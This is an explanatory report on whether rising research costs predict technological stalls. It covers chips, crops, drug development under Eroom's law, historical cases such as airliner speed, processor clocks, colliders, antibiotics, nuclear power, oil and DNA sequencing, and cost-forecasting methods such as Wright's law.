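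The choice of companies matters more. Among listed companies alone, patents per research dollar ended below their starting level, which agrees with older studies. But breakthrough patenting has shifted from manufacturers, which produced 73% of breakthrough patents in the 1970s and 12% in the 2010s, to software, telecommunications and service companies. A study limited to long-established fields can find that research is getting harder in each of them even while new fields keep appearing.

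On the second link, Fort and colleagues found that companies whose stock of patents grew faster also had faster growth in sales per worker, and that this relationship did not weaken. The part of sales growth per worker that patents did not account for declined from the early 1990s. They suggest that ideas may be spreading less easily between companies, but they leave the cause open. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, from the Economic Innovation Group, the research organization where Goldschlag works, lists slower labor force growth and the political influence of large companies as other possible causes.

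Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* goes further and blames markets. It cites Decker and colleagues, who found that less productive US companies had gained market share from more productive ones, and Akcigit and Ates, who found that lagging companies had become less likely to catch up with leaders. In the essay's hypothetical example, plant breeders keep producing better seeds, but farmers don't buy them because they haven't heard of them or think them too risky. Yields would then stagnate even though research was succeeding, and anyone using yields to measure ideas would wrongly conclude that ideas had run out.

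This explanation could apply to crops, companies and the whole economy, but hardly to chips. Transistor density is a physical property of the chip, so customers failing to adopt good designs cannot explain why it took 18 times as much research effort to keep density growing at the same rate. AI benchmark scores don't depend on adoption either. Weak markets could reduce the revenue that pays for AI research, but they wouldn't raise the cost of gaining a point on a capability index.

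Patents are also an imperfect measure, because companies keep many inventions as trade secrets and a patent on a minor feature counts as much as one on a new kind of engine unless someone adjusts for quality. Bloom and colleagues also suggested that established companies may do more "defensive" research to protect their market position. This could produce many patents but little growth, although the steady link between patents and sales is evidence against it being the main explanation. The patent data also cover the recent AI boom poorly, because the counts stop with applications filed in 2016 and the breakthrough measure stops in 2011.

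The two studies also count different things. Bloom and colleagues count percentage improvements, while Fort and colleagues count patents, which vary in how much they improve a technology. If each new patent brings a smaller percentage improvement than the last, patents per dollar can rise while percentage growth per dollar falls. Fort and colleagues accept that their results concern the number of new patents, and that more patents each year need not mean faster percentage growth in the total stock.

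They also argue that an economist who can choose a different β for every field and period can fit any record, so a good fit does not confirm the theory. This objection is fair. The value of 0.2 for chips summarizes what happened between 1971 and 2014, and the method does not guarantee that it will hold for the next generation of chips, let alone for AI.

Research productivity may also have fallen partly because the growing research workforce draws in less able people. One estimate puts the average ability of US researchers about 49% lower than in 1960, which would account for roughly 1.2 percentage points of the 5% yearly fall in research productivity. Ekerdt and Wu, whom Fort and colleagues cite, show that a decline of this kind is temporary, because it comes from the expansion of the workforce and not from a shortage of ideas. If so, the true β for the economy is below 3.

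Bloom and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply, though Fort and colleagues thank Bloom and Jones for comments. The dispute does not affect the chip record, but it makes the economy-wide record much harder to interpret.

### Fields whose funding kept growing

Research costs in chips were rising in 1981, 1991 and 2001, and each time density went on growing at its old rate. Treating rising costs as a sign of an imminent stall would have produced false alarms in all three years, and similar ones in crops. None of these fields stalled during the period studied, so the records cannot show how often a stall follows rising costs, or whether costs behave differently just before one.

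The sample also favors fields that kept improving, because Bloom and colleagues chose fields where they could measure both research and results well, and people rarely keep careful statistics on a technology they have stopped improving. None of these fields grew as fast as AI, either. Chip research grew by about 7% a year and Chinese corporate research by about 22%, while the cost of training frontier AI models has been growing about 3.5-fold a year. A field can sustain slowly rising costs for half a century, but whether it can sustain a steep rise for a decade depends on who is funding it.

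Of the US records, the economy-wide one comes closest to a slowdown, and growth in research effort also slowed in that record. Effort rose only about 1.7-fold between the 1980s and the 2000s, or roughly 2.5% a year, well below the long-run average of 4.3%. Bloom and colleagues think slower growth in research inputs may have contributed to the weak productivity growth of the early twenty-first century. Fort and colleagues and Asterisk propose competing explanations, and the data don't show which is right.

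Corn offers some evidence of what happens when research stops growing. Total US agricultural research stayed roughly flat between 1980 and 2008, although research on corn seed was expanding. Yields rose by a steady 1.5 bushels an acre each year, from roughly 100 bushels to about 150, so the percentage growth rate fell by a third, from 1.5% a year to 1%. The model predicts this straight-line growth when research effort is flat and β is 1. That value is far below the 4.5 to 7.2 in the table, largely because the two are based on different counts of research.

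## Drug development and its rising cost per medicine

Drug companies' spending per new medicine rose between 1950 and 2010, and the total rise was larger than the one Bloom and colleagues found for chips or for the whole US economy. In 2012, Jack Scannell and colleagues found that the number of new drugs US regulators approved per inflation-adjusted dollar of industry research spending had halved roughly every nine years. They named the pattern Eroom's law, after Moore's law, with "Moore" spelled backwards.

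Halving every nine years compounds to a hundredfold fall over 60 years. The 2012 paper estimated the fall at about 80-fold, and Scannell's later essay for the OECD, *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D*, at about 100-fold. By 2010, according to Soft Machines' *Decelerating change in the pharmaceutical industry*, the industry was spending an average of $2.17 billion per new drug, including the cost of failures. A hundredfold rise implies that a new drug cost about $20 million in 1950, at the same prices. Some of the increase reflects higher pay for researchers, since Eroom's law adjusts for inflation but not for rising wages.

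Drug research tools became far cheaper over the same decades. Laboratories adopted DNA sequencing, automated screening, computer-aided design and better methods for determining protein structures, and the cost of sequencing fell even faster than the cost of computing. Any explanation of Eroom's law has to account for why these gains did not make new medicines cheaper to develop.

### How many drugs the money bought

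The number of new drugs never collapsed. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) *Summary of NDA Approvals & Receipts, 1938 to the present* counts the new molecular entities, or active ingredients that nobody had marketed before, approved each year. FDA's *Advancing Health Through Innovation* (2026) extends the count to 2025. The last column of the table applies the nine-year doubling in cost to the middle of each decade.

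| Period | New drugs a year, on average | Lowest and highest year | Cost per drug on the nine-year trend (1950s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | 20 | 10 to 32 | 1 |
| 1960s | 15 | 5 to 23 | 2 |
| 1970s | 17 | 10 to 25 | 5 |
| 1980s | 22 | 12 to 30 | 10 |
| 1990s | 31 | 22 to 53 | 22 |
| 2000s | 24 | 17 to 36 | 47 |
| 2010s | 38 | 21 to 59 | trend ended |
| 2020–2025 | 48 | 37 to 54 | trend ended |

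Companies won slightly more approvals in the 2000s than in the 1950s, at about 47 times the cost per drug. Real spending must therefore have risen about 55-fold between the two decades, or 8% a year. An unusually high number of approvals in 1996 raised the 1990s total, probably because the FDA was using new fees from manufacturers to clear a backlog. From 2004 the count also includes some biological medicines that a different part of the agency used to handle.

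When the number of new drugs approved each year is constant, the total grows linearly rather than exponentially, so its percentage growth falls. The FDA approved about 190 new drugs during the 1940s, so another 20 a year initially increased that total by about 10% annually. By 2010 the total was nearly 1,500, and 24 more a year increased it by less than 2%. Progress in medicine therefore slowed drastically by the percentage measure that economists apply to chips, even though the number of new drugs each year did not fall.

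If A is the stock of drugs, the growth model's formula for absolute improvement, αS × A^(1−β), gives a rough estimate of β for drug development. Between 1950 and 2010, the number of drugs added each year stayed about constant, while spending S rose about 100-fold and A rose nearly eightfold. For yearly additions to stay constant, A^(β−1) must also have risen about 100-fold, which makes β about 3.3. Counting medicines older than 1940 would raise the estimate, and adjusting spending for wages would lower it. With either adjustment, β for drugs still seems much closer to the value for the whole economy than to the value for chips.

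### Why each drug cost more

Scannell and colleagues proposed four causes in 2012. Scannell has since put more weight on a fifth, the poor quality of the laboratory models that companies use to predict how patients will respond. In *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, he told Lubroth that the original four still broadly explain the period up to 2010.

The first is competition from old drugs, which he calls the "better than the Beatles" problem. Songwriters would struggle to sell new music if every Beatles record were nearly free and listeners never tired of them. Similarly, when a drug's patent expires, other manufacturers sell generic copies that work just as well, often at around 10% of the original price. Generics made up about a third of US prescriptions in 1994 and make up more than 90% today. A new antidepressant has to beat cheap older ones, almost all of which were launched by the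 early 1990s. Antibiotics met the same problem earlier.

This can raise the cost of progress even if ideas are as plentiful as ever, because success in one disease pushes research towards diseases that are harder to treat, such as advanced Alzheimer's and some cancers that have spread. But it cannot be the whole explanation, because health systems did not begin to favor generics until the 1980s, and by 1980 the cost per drug had already risen about tenfold on the nine-year trend.

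A 1938 law required manufacturers to show only that a drug was safe. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, Congress also required them to prove effectiveness through controlled trials, and some applications grew to hundreds of volumes. The FDA approved about 20 new drugs a year in the decade before 1962 and 13 a year in the decade after. That is a one-time drop, while Eroom's law describes a steady fall over six decades. Scannell argues that each later drug scandal tightened the requirements and that regulators rarely loosened them afterwards. He would now rename this cause, because regulators probably reflect what society expects, and few people would want researchers to treat patients as they did in the 1950s.

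Deloitte's *Sixteen Years of Watching the Needle Move*, a review of the consulting firm's annual studies, describes how flexible regulators, trial plans agreed in advance and concentrated investment cut development times for Covid-19 products. So some of the usual delay was avoidable. But Deloitte's estimate of the cost per drug rose in 2025, even though 33 of the 46 new drugs that the FDA approved that year went through at least one of the agency's programs for speeding up development or review.

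The third cause is the habit of responding to problems with more money and more staff. Research had been extremely profitable since at least the 1960s, and a large budget brought status, so managers had little reason to economize. If that is right, part of the hundredfold rise came from companies' willingness to spend, and the rise overstates how much harder drugs became to find. Dan Chancellor of the data firm Norstella, in Pharmaceutical Executive's *Why Dealmaking Is Now a Survival Skill* (2026), put the average cost of bringing one drug into the development pipeline at $108 million, with a fourfold gap between the most and least efficient large companies. Differences in the diseases they work on could explain some of that gap, but probably not all of it.

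High prices can also draw in too many competitors. Scannell suspects that cancer research has become a gold rush, in which many companies chase the same few biological targets and more of their drug candidates fail. If AI works as well as people hope, he expects similar rushes in parts of drug research and thinks the profits will go to whoever controls the remaining bottlenecks.

### Mass screening and poor models

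The fourth cause is what Scannell calls the brute-force bias, the belief that testing more compounds will produce more medicines. From the 1980s, companies built their research around single proteins that they hoped a drug would act on, and used robots to test huge libraries of compounds against each one. Yet the share of drugs that succeeded in human trials stayed flat for fifty years. About 90% of drug candidates still fail in people, although nearly all had worked in animals or cells.

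Chemists using older methods tested far fewer compounds but learned more about each. In the early 1970s, chemists developing drugs to reduce stomach acid tested some compounds in live animals, which let them measure acid production, drug levels and side effects together. Target-based screening found compounds that bound tightly to a protein but often had other faults that chemists could not fix later.

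Scannell's fifth cause explains why testing more compounds helped so little. He judges a laboratory model by its predictive validity, the correlation between its ranking of drug candidates and how they would rank in patients. He finds that raising this correlation by 0.1 can help as much as testing a hundred times as many compounds.

Suppose the true merit of compounds follows a bell curve, and a company tests some of them in a model and develops the top scorer. That compound's expected merit is the correlation between test scores and true merit, multiplied by how far above average the best score usually lies. The best score lies about 3.9 standard deviations above average with 10,000 compounds and about 4.9 with a million.

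| Compounds tested | Correlation with results in patients | Expected merit of the winner, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 10,000 | 0.5 | 1.9 |

The best drug candidate in a very large group is only a little better than the best in a large one, so the returns from testing more candidates shrink rapidly. A better model improves every choice in proportion to the model's improvement.

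Good disease models also tend to fall out of use. Animal tests for bacterial infections and high blood pressure predicted human results well, so they led to effective drugs, which became cheap generics and left little reason to research those diseases further. The models still in use are disproportionately those that predict human results poorly, for diseases such as Alzheimer's and advanced cancer. Companies have a weak incentive to replace them, because once a firm publishes early trial results, its competitors can pursue the same target without paying for the model. As of 2018, companies had about 1,500 cancer compounds in human trials, and nearly everyone involved considered the models behind them inadequate.

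This is the one cause with an AI parallel in the literature. Lubroth asked Scannell whether AI in drug discovery is another case of brute-force bias, in which more computing and data substitute for validity. Scannell said that some AI companies choose whichever biological model is easiest to automate and then produce wrong answers faster. Others start from human data or realistic biology and use AI to test more within it, which he thinks could be very powerful. He was discussing AI as a tool for finding drugs, not the cost of building better AI.

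Early results from AI in drug development are mixed. IQVIA Institute's *Global R&D Trends 2026* (2026) reports higher success rates among AI-driven drug programs, but Deloitte's Colin Terry said that in 2025 AI had not yet cut costs across the industry and was probably adding to them. Scannell compares this to American factories that replaced one big steam engine with one big electric motor. They gained little until, decades later, they rebuilt their factory floors around small motors.

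### The break after 2010

Ringel and colleagues reported in 2020 that Eroom's law had broken around 2010, with a modest recovery in new drugs per dollar. *The endless frontier?* lists changes that fit this recovery, including a steady rise in yearly approvals and the use of biological markers to match cancer drugs to patients. Scannell is more cautious and describes the trend since 2010 as flat.

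Drug approvals rose from about 28 a year in 2008–2012 to about 47 in 2021–2025. If new drugs per dollar stayed flat, real spending grew about 4% a year, roughly half its earlier pace. In the semi-endogenous model, slower growth in effort should have slowed progress, but approvals rose. Something other than money must have helped, unless the average new drug became a smaller advance.

The cost per new drug stopped rising around 2010, and advances in genetics seem to have helped. Researchers can now identify groups of patients whose illness comes from the same faulty gene, and for such diseases they can build models that predict well. But many of these diseases are rare, and the number of eligible patients per new drug has fallen. Half of the 46 drugs that the FDA approved in 2025 were for conditions affecting fewer than 200,000 Americans. The improvement in cost per patient who could benefit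 is therefore smaller, if there is any, though a drug for a rare disease can matter enormously to the few who need it.

Later data mostly support a flat trend. *The pharmaceutical productivity gap* (2024) examined the finances of the 200 largest drug companies and more than 80,000 clinical trials between 2012 and 2023. It puts the cost of a novel drug above $3.5 billion and finds a recent stabilization but no lasting turnaround, mainly because too many drugs still fail in late trials.

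Deloitte tracks the late-stage drugs of the largest pharmaceutical companies, originally 12 and now 20. Their average cost of taking a drug from discovery to launch rose from $1.19 billion in 2010 to $2.23 billion in 2024 and $2.67 billion in 2025. US consumer prices rose by about half over those 15 years. If Deloitte's figures are not adjusted for inflation, the real cost also rose by about half. Under Eroom's law, it would have more than tripled, so the cost at these companies is still rising, but more slowly than before.

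Estimates of drug development costs vary so much by method that only comparisons within one series are very informative. *The Millennia-Long Development of Drugs Associated with the 80-Year-Old Artificial Intelligence Story* reports published estimates from $161 million to $4.54 billion per drug. Between a third and a half of the total is the cost of capital, which is what investors could have earned elsewhere while they waited. Estimates also depend on which companies are included. *Rewiring Drug Research and Development through Human Data-Driven Discovery (HD3)* compares a median of $985 million, from public data on mostly small and mid-sized firms, with an average of about $2.8 billion, from the confidential records of ten large ones.

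The most worrying recent figures are about drugs entering the pipeline. Chancellor told Pharmaceutical Executive in August 2026 that the top 25 companies had added 32% fewer drugs over five years while raising research spending by 45%. Spending per new pipeline drug therefore more than doubled, a much faster rise than under Eroom's law. Chancellor said this was because companies now hold candidates to a higher standard before paying for expensive trials. First-stage trials, the earliest tests in people, account for 38% of disclosed failures, up from 32% in 2020.

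If companies are only dropping weak drugs sooner, approvals should hold up despite the smaller pipeline, and so far they have. *Every breakthrough in medicine in 2026... so far* (Hume, 2026) reports 46 new approvals by mid-October 2026, as many as the FDA counted in all of 2025. But those drugs entered the pipeline many years ago, so their approval is only weak evidence about the effects of its recent shrinkage. IQVIA Institute expects 70 to 80 new substances to launch worldwide each year for the next five years, close to the 79 of 2025. It also found that trials had become longer again, with three more months between one trial and the next.

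### Falling returns and continued spending

The return on research may give an early sign that funders will stop paying. In the early 1960s, the drug industry's net income was about twice its research spending. Growing profits covered the rising cost until about 2000. Returns then fell, and the industry now spends more on research than it earns in net income. Scannell thinks returns in recent years were probably below the cost of capital.

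Deloitte estimates the return that companies can expect from their late-stage drugs. Its *Ten years on* (2019) describes the method, which finds the annual interest rate at which development costs balance 21 years of forecast sales. The expected return fell from 10.1% in 2010 to 1.5% in 2019, with a brief recovery to 7.2% in 2014. It reached 6.8% in 2021, then fell to 1.2% in 2022, the lowest in the series. Most of that last swing came from the method, because Covid-19 products left the late-stage group once regulators approved them. The expected return had risen to 7.0% by 2025.

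The recovery depends on very few products. Deloitte calculates that the 2025 return would have been 2.9% without GLP-1 drugs, the class that includes the new obesity treatments. Obesity drugs rose from 1% of forecast sales in 2022 to 25% in 2025. Average forecast peak sales per drug are $598 million with GLP-1 drugs and $353 million without them.

Drug companies kept raising their research budgets throughout the 2010s even as returns fell, and approvals rose, so the falling return was not a sign that research was about to shrink. In *Cancer medicines*, Scannell attributes this persistence to the lopsided distribution of profits. A few very successful drugs earn most of the money, so as long as some company has such a success, managers elsewhere can plausibly defend their own research, even if the average project loses money.

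Expiring patents also push drug companies to keep funding research. Large companies will lose protection on drugs with about $500 billion in sales between 2026 and 2032, and a company that stopped looking for replacements would shrink as its old products lost sales to generics. Drug companies could also pay for research with profits from earlier medicines, an option that loss-making AI developers lack. Falling returns may still have contributed to the slower growth in research spending after 2010, since they came first, but that slowdown took a decade or more and budgets kept growing.

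Both pessimists and optimists have misjudged the future of drug discovery. Scannell recounts in his OECD essay that Steward and Wibberley asked in *Nature* in 1980 what was slowing drug innovation, and that Weatherall speculated in the same journal two years later about an end to the search for new drugs. Approvals instead rose from 17 a year in the 1970s to 31 in the 1990s. By 1997, rapid progress against AIDS had people celebrating the return of a golden age, but approvals fell to 24 a year in the following decade.

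Soft Machines extended Eroom's law to 2329, when a single drug would cost more than the world's entire economic output, and called the extrapolation ludicrous. The trend held for about 60 years, as companies paid more and more for a roughly constant number of drugs, with no sudden stop. It then eased while research spending was still growing.

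## Technologies that did and did not stall after costs rose

Chips, crops and drugs all kept advancing for decades while each advance cost more, but a fair test of whether rising costs predict a slowdown also needs technologies that did stall. Five well-known examples are airliner speed, processor clock speed, particle collider energy, new classes of antibiotics and nuclear power plant construction in the United States. US oil output and DNA sequencing are useful contrasts because oil output recovered after a long decline, and sequencing costs stopped falling for a while with little warning.

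These cases are hand-picked and famous for how they turned out, so the share that stalled doesn't indicate how often technologies stall. They can still show how long costs rose before each trend ended, what ended it, and whether engineers found another way forward.

### Airliners and processor clocks

Airliners became much faster between the 1930s and the 1950s, but the cost of developing them rose far more than their speed. AVweb's *Is Supersonic Just A Loser?* describes how the Douglas DC-3 doubled the cruising speed of earlier planes, the piston airliners built after the Second World War nearly doubled it again, and the first jet airliner, the Comet, added almost 50% more. The DC-3, which entered service in 1936, cost about $4 million to develop in 2004 dollars. The Boeing 707 of 1958 cost about $1.3 billion to develop, some 300 times as much, and flew roughly three times as fast.

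Airliner speeds have hardly changed since the 707, which cruised at 525 knots. By 2009, airliners were cruising at 480 to 510 knots. In MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn't commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?*, the aeronautics professor Mark Drela gives fuel economy as the main reason. Newer engines send up to 93% of incoming air around the turbine instead of through it, which saves fuel but works best at lower speeds. A slower plane also needs less wing sweep, which makes it lighter and cheaper.

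In 1962 Britain and France agreed to build Concorde, an airliner that would fly at twice the speed of sound, at an estimated cost of £70 million. By 1976 the cost had reached £1.5 billion to £2.1 billion, or seven to nine times the estimate after adjusting for inflation. At supersonic speeds a plane gets only about half as much lift for its drag as a slower plane, so it burns far more fuel. The manufacturers forecast a market for 350 aircraft but built 20, of which airlines flew 14.

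Noise and politics closed off the rest of the market for supersonic airliners. In 1964 the US government set off 1,253 sonic booms over Oklahoma City to find out how much noise people would tolerate, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde* (2026). Congress stopped funding Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, and regulators banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973. Concorde flew from 1976 to 2003 and had no successor.

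Supersonic passenger flight may return. In June 2026 the Federal Aviation Administration proposed replacing the 1973 ban with a noise limit, and it hopes to finish the rule by mid-2027. *Concorde's heir fires up its engine core* (Kardoudi, 2026) reports that Boom Supersonic, a US company, has since run the core of its planned airliner's engine for the first time. The company also plans to use that core in turbines that power AI data centers. The airliner would fly at 1.7 times the speed of sound, slower than Concorde. Boom had aimed for 2029, but United Airlines' chief executive expects it to take longer, according to EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic's Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026).

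The cost of progress therefore rose for at least 22 years before airliner speed stalled, which supports treating rising costs as a warning sign. But the rise was no help in predicting when the stall would come. The DC-6 of 1946 cost more than 30 times as much to develop as the DC-3, and the faster jet airliners were still to come. Development costs also kept rising after speed stalled, about elevenfold between the 707 and the Airbus A380 of 2007, because manufacturers were then paying for larger and more economical planes.

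Processors ran into a harder limit on clock speed, the number of steps a processor takes each second. Intel's 486 ran at 25 million steps a second in 1989, and its fastest Pentium 4 ran at 3.8 billion in late 2004, a rise of about 38% a year. Twenty years later, Intel's fastest desktop chip reached 6.2 billion, and only on its best cores, a rise of about 2.5% a year.

Heat ended the steady rise in chip clock speeds. The power a transistor uses when it switches is proportional to its capacitance times the square of the voltage times the clock speed. Each generation of chips used to shrink transistors to 0.7 of their former width. Capacitance and voltage fell by the same factor, so each transistor used half as much power even when clock speed rose 1.4-fold. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so heat per square millimeter stayed the same. By the early 2000s, engineers could no longer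 lower the voltage much, because transistors that run at very low voltages leak current even when they are off. If the voltage stays fixed and clock speed still rises 1.4-fold, each transistor uses as much power as before. Because twice as many fit in the same area, heat per square millimeter doubles with each generation.

Computing kept advancing after clock speeds stalled. Intel gave up on a 4 GHz Pentium 4 in October 2004 and began selling chips with two processor cores in 2005. Graphics chips took parallel processing much further, with thousands of simple units running at modest clock speeds, and developers now train AI models on their descendants.

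Bloom and colleagues found that research effort in the chip industry had been rising since 1971, but clock speed did not stall until 2004. The same rising effort supported transistor density, which kept growing at its old rate for another ten years. Rising cost therefore did not show which of the two trends was about to end. Heat was a much better guide. The first Pentium gave off about 15 watts in 1993 and the last Pentium 4s about 115, according to Intel's public specifications.

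### Colliders, antibiotics and reactors

Particle colliders smash beams of particles together, and physicists need higher energies to produce heavier particles. Physicists track progress with the Livingston plot, which charts the energy accelerators have reached over time. *The socio-economic impact of a breakthrough in the particle accelerators' technology* (2018) notes that energy rose mainly because new technologies replaced old ones, and much less because engineers improved existing machines. Among machines that collide protons or antiprotons, the record rose from about 0.06 trillion electronvolts in 1971 to 1.8 trillion by 1987, or 23% a year. The Large Hadron Collider reached 13.6 trillion in 2022, so growth from 1987 to 2022 averaged about 6% a year.

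The slowdown came after a cut in funding. The United States had begun building the Superconducting Super Collider, which would have reached 40 trillion electronvolts. Its estimated cost rose from $4.4 billion in 1987 to about $11 billion in 1993, and Congress cancelled it that October after about $2 billion had been spent. The alternatives were expensive too, because the energy of protons in a ring is proportional to the strength of the magnets times the radius of the ring. Magnets in the Large Hadron Collider are only about twice as strong as those in the machine that set the 1987 record, so any large increase in energy requires a much bigger tunnel. CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, has proposed a ring of about 91 kilometers that could reach about 85 trillion electronvolts, but not before the 2070s.

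There is little evidence that the cost of colliders per unit of energy rose before progress stalled. The largest machines became more expensive, but the cost per unit of energy fell for decades because each new technology was so much better than the last. The clearest sign of trouble was the growing cost estimate for a single project, which appeared only six years before that project was cancelled.

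No long-run data series isolates the cost of finding a new class of antibiotics, a group of drugs that attack bacteria in a new way. If that cost followed Eroom's law, it was about 2.5 times as high in 1962 as in 1950. After 1962, companies introduced no major new class until 2000. They had found most antibiotics of the golden era by testing soil microbes, but that method became less productive as it kept turning up the same compounds. Modern screening did little better. Between 1995 and 2001, the company now called GSK ran about 70 large screening campaigns for antibacterial drugs and got only five promising compounds.

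Demand for new antibiotics was also weak, because patients take an antibiotic for only a week or two and doctors hold new ones in reserve to limit resistance. The US company Achaogen won approval for a new antibiotic in June 2018 and filed for bankruptcy the following April. A few new classes have reached patients since 2000, including GSK's gepotidacin for urinary infections in 2025, so the stall has eased slightly. Antibiotic development stalled after costs rose, but costs were rising for heart and cancer drugs at the same time, and those fields kept producing new medicines.

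The US nuclear industry is the case where the price of the finished product rose. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, plotted the cost of electricity from American nuclear plants by the year each plant opened. The cost varied widely but generally rose two- to threefold, and for several decades experts' forecasts were too low by a factor of about three. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered between 1974 and 1978, and placed no new orders for 30 years after 1978.

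Slower growth in electricity demand helped end the nuclear boom. US electricity use had been growing about 7% a year, but that rate fell by more than half after the 1973 oil crisis, so utilities needed fewer plants. The Three Mile Island accident in March 1979 made a revival harder, but orders had already stopped by then. Some of the cost increase also came too late to serve as a warning, because many of the most expensive plants opened in the 1980s. The two reactors that Georgia Power and its partners finished in 2023 and 2024 cost about $35 billion, against an original estimate of about $14 billion, and did not revive nuclear construction. Solar panels, another low-carbon source, progressed far more, and their price fell about 2,330-fold between 1956 and 2013.

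### Oil and DNA sequencing

American oil output peaked in 1970 at 9.6 million barrels a day. In 1956, the geologist M. King Hubbert had predicted a peak at about that date by assuming that production would follow a bell-shaped curve. Output fell for most of the next 38 years, to 5 million barrels a day in 2008. Adjusted for inflation, the average US well cost about three times as much in 2000 as in 1960, and the cost multiplied again in the boom that followed.

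U.S. oil output stopped declining after 2008 because companies had learned to drill sideways through shale, a dense rock, and crack it open with high-pressure water so that the oil could flow. Oil prices above $100 a barrel paid for years of trial and error. Output passed its 1970 record in 2018 and reached 13.2 million barrels a day in 2024. Rising costs would therefore have been a correct warning in the 1960s, before a decline that lasted almost four decades, but a misleading one in 2008.

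Hubbert's forecast for the world was much less accurate. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) recounts that he expected global oil output to peak between 1985 and 2000, and that many later forecasts of an imminent peak have also failed. Forecasters had plenty of data and were right that the amount of oil in the ground is finite.

The fall in DNA sequencing costs slowed for about three years and then sped up again. Reading one human genome cost about $95 million in 2001 and less than $10,000 by the end of 2011. In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost fell by an average of about 57% a year. It then only halved over the next three years, to about $4,000 at the start of 2015. Most laboratories were buying their machines from Illumina, which probably had little reason to cut prices faster. Newer machines brought the cost down to about $1,400 within the following year,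 and it had fallen to about $500 by 2022.

No long rise in cost came before the pause, so it counts as a miss for rising cost as a warning sign. But the series tracks the price of an existing capability and leaves out what companies spent on inventing better machines, and that spending may have been rising all along.

### Hits, false alarms and misses

The table lists the seven cases alongside the records for chips, crops and drugs. A hit is a stall that followed a rise in cost.

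| Technology | Rise in the cost of progress beforehand | What ended the trend | Another route | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner speed | 300-fold per new airliner, 1936–1958 | Fuel cost, noise and a funding cut in 1971 | None in service yet | Hit |
| Processor clock speed | 6.8% a year in chip research, 1971–2004 | Heat | Parallel computing | Hit |
| Collider energy | Estimate for one project up 2.5-fold, 1987–1993 | Funding cut in 1993 and limits on magnets | The Large Hadron Collider, at a third of the cancelled energy | Hit, on thin evidence |
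| Antibiotic classes | About 2.5-fold, 1950–1962, if they matched other drugs | A worn-out search method and weak demand | A few new classes since 2000 | Hit, on thin evidence |
| US nuclear construction | Two- to threefold, partly after orders stopped | Slower growth in demand, and cost | Almost none in the United States | Hit |
| US oil output | Threefold per well, 1960–2000, then more | Depletion, from 1970 to 2008 | Shale drilling | False alarm by 2008 |
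| DNA sequencing | None on record | Probably weak competition, 2012–2015 | Newer machines | Miss, on thin evidence |
| Chip density | 18-fold, 1971–2014 | No stall, but slower growth after 2014 | Joined pieces of silicon | False alarm |
| Crop yields | Six- to 24-fold, 1969–2009 | No stall | None needed | False alarm |
| New drugs | About 100-fold, 1950–2010 | No stall | Genetics, from about 2010 | False alarm |

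Costs rose in nine of the ten cases, and five of those nine stalled. In the tenth, progress paused even though costs did not visibly rise. Rising costs therefore did not distinguish the technologies that stalled from those that did not. Five in nine is also much too high an estimate of the risk of a stall, because someone looking for stalls chose half of the cases.

Rising cost is an even worse predictor of a stall when the forecast has a deadline. The periods of rising cost in the table for airliner speed, clock speed, chip density, crops and drugs add up to 198 years. Someone who predicted in each of those years that a stall would come within two years would have been right in four of them (about 2%), the last two before airliner speed stalled and the last two before clock speed did. Counting the slower growth of chip density after 2014 as a stall would raise the total to six (about 3%).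 These figures assume that cost rose steadily within each period, and the two chip records share one research budget, but no reasonable adjustment would make the forecast reliable.

### What data on many technologies show

Larger samples avoid some of the problems of famous cases. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production figures for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, over periods of 10 to 39 years. They tested six forecasting formulas by hindcasting, which means using only the data available up to some past year to forecast the years after it, then comparing the forecast with what happened.

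Wright's law gave the best cost forecasts, and Moore's law came close behind. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed for airplanes in 1936, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time total production to date doubles. Under the general form of Moore's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each year. Nagy and colleagues dropped a third formula that combined the two because it forecast badly despite fitting past data well.

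Wright's law and Moore's law perform similarly because production of nearly every technology in the sample grew exponentially. If total production grows at rate g, and w measures how strongly cost responds to production, then Wright's law implies that cost falls at the constant rate w × g, which is Moore's law. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that the two laws' forecasts usually miss in the same direction and by similar amounts.

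The formulas come apart when production stops growing. Suppose yearly production freezes. Total production then grows along a straight line, as 1 + gt times its level at the freeze, and Wright's law gives

rate of cost decline = wg / (1 + gt)

Under Wright's law, if production stops growing, the rate of cost decline halves after 1/g years, where g is the earlier growth rate of production. For production that had been growing 10% a year, that is about ten years. The semi-endogenous model gives the same halving time for a field whose research effort freezes. Under Moore's law, costs would keep falling at the same rate despite the production freeze. Nagy and colleagues could not test this difference, because production rarely fell much for any technology in their data. Their finding that trends persist therefore comes almost entirely from technologies whose inputs were still growing.

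Forecast errors grow quickly with time. Nagy and colleagues used data up to 2009 to forecast the cost of electricity from rooftop solar panels. They expected 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, within a range of 3 to 12, and 2 cents in 2030, within a range of 0.4 to 11. The top of the range was four times the bottom for 2020 and almost thirty times the bottom for 2030.

Farmer and Lafond worked out why. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk, a path that follows a steady trend but also takes a random step each year. The random steps accumulate, and the forecaster also has to estimate the trend itself from limited data. In the simplest version, the squared error for a forecast τ years ahead, based on m yearly changes, grows in proportion to

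τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from the accumulated random steps, and the second from the error in the estimated trend. The second term is the larger one when the forecast reaches further ahead than the data reach back. Farmer and Lafond ran more than 6,000 hindcasts to test a refined version, in which consecutive steps tend to go in the same direction, and the errors grew about as predicted.

The paper applies its forecasting formula to solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013 and had been getting about 10% cheaper each year since 1980. The formula and the paper's estimates give the forecasts below. The actual price should fall within the forecast range about two times in three.

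| Year | Expected price per watt, in 2013 dollars | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.74 | $0.64 to $0.86 |
| 2018 | $0.50 | $0.31 to $0.80 |
| 2023 | $0.30 | $0.15 to $0.62 |
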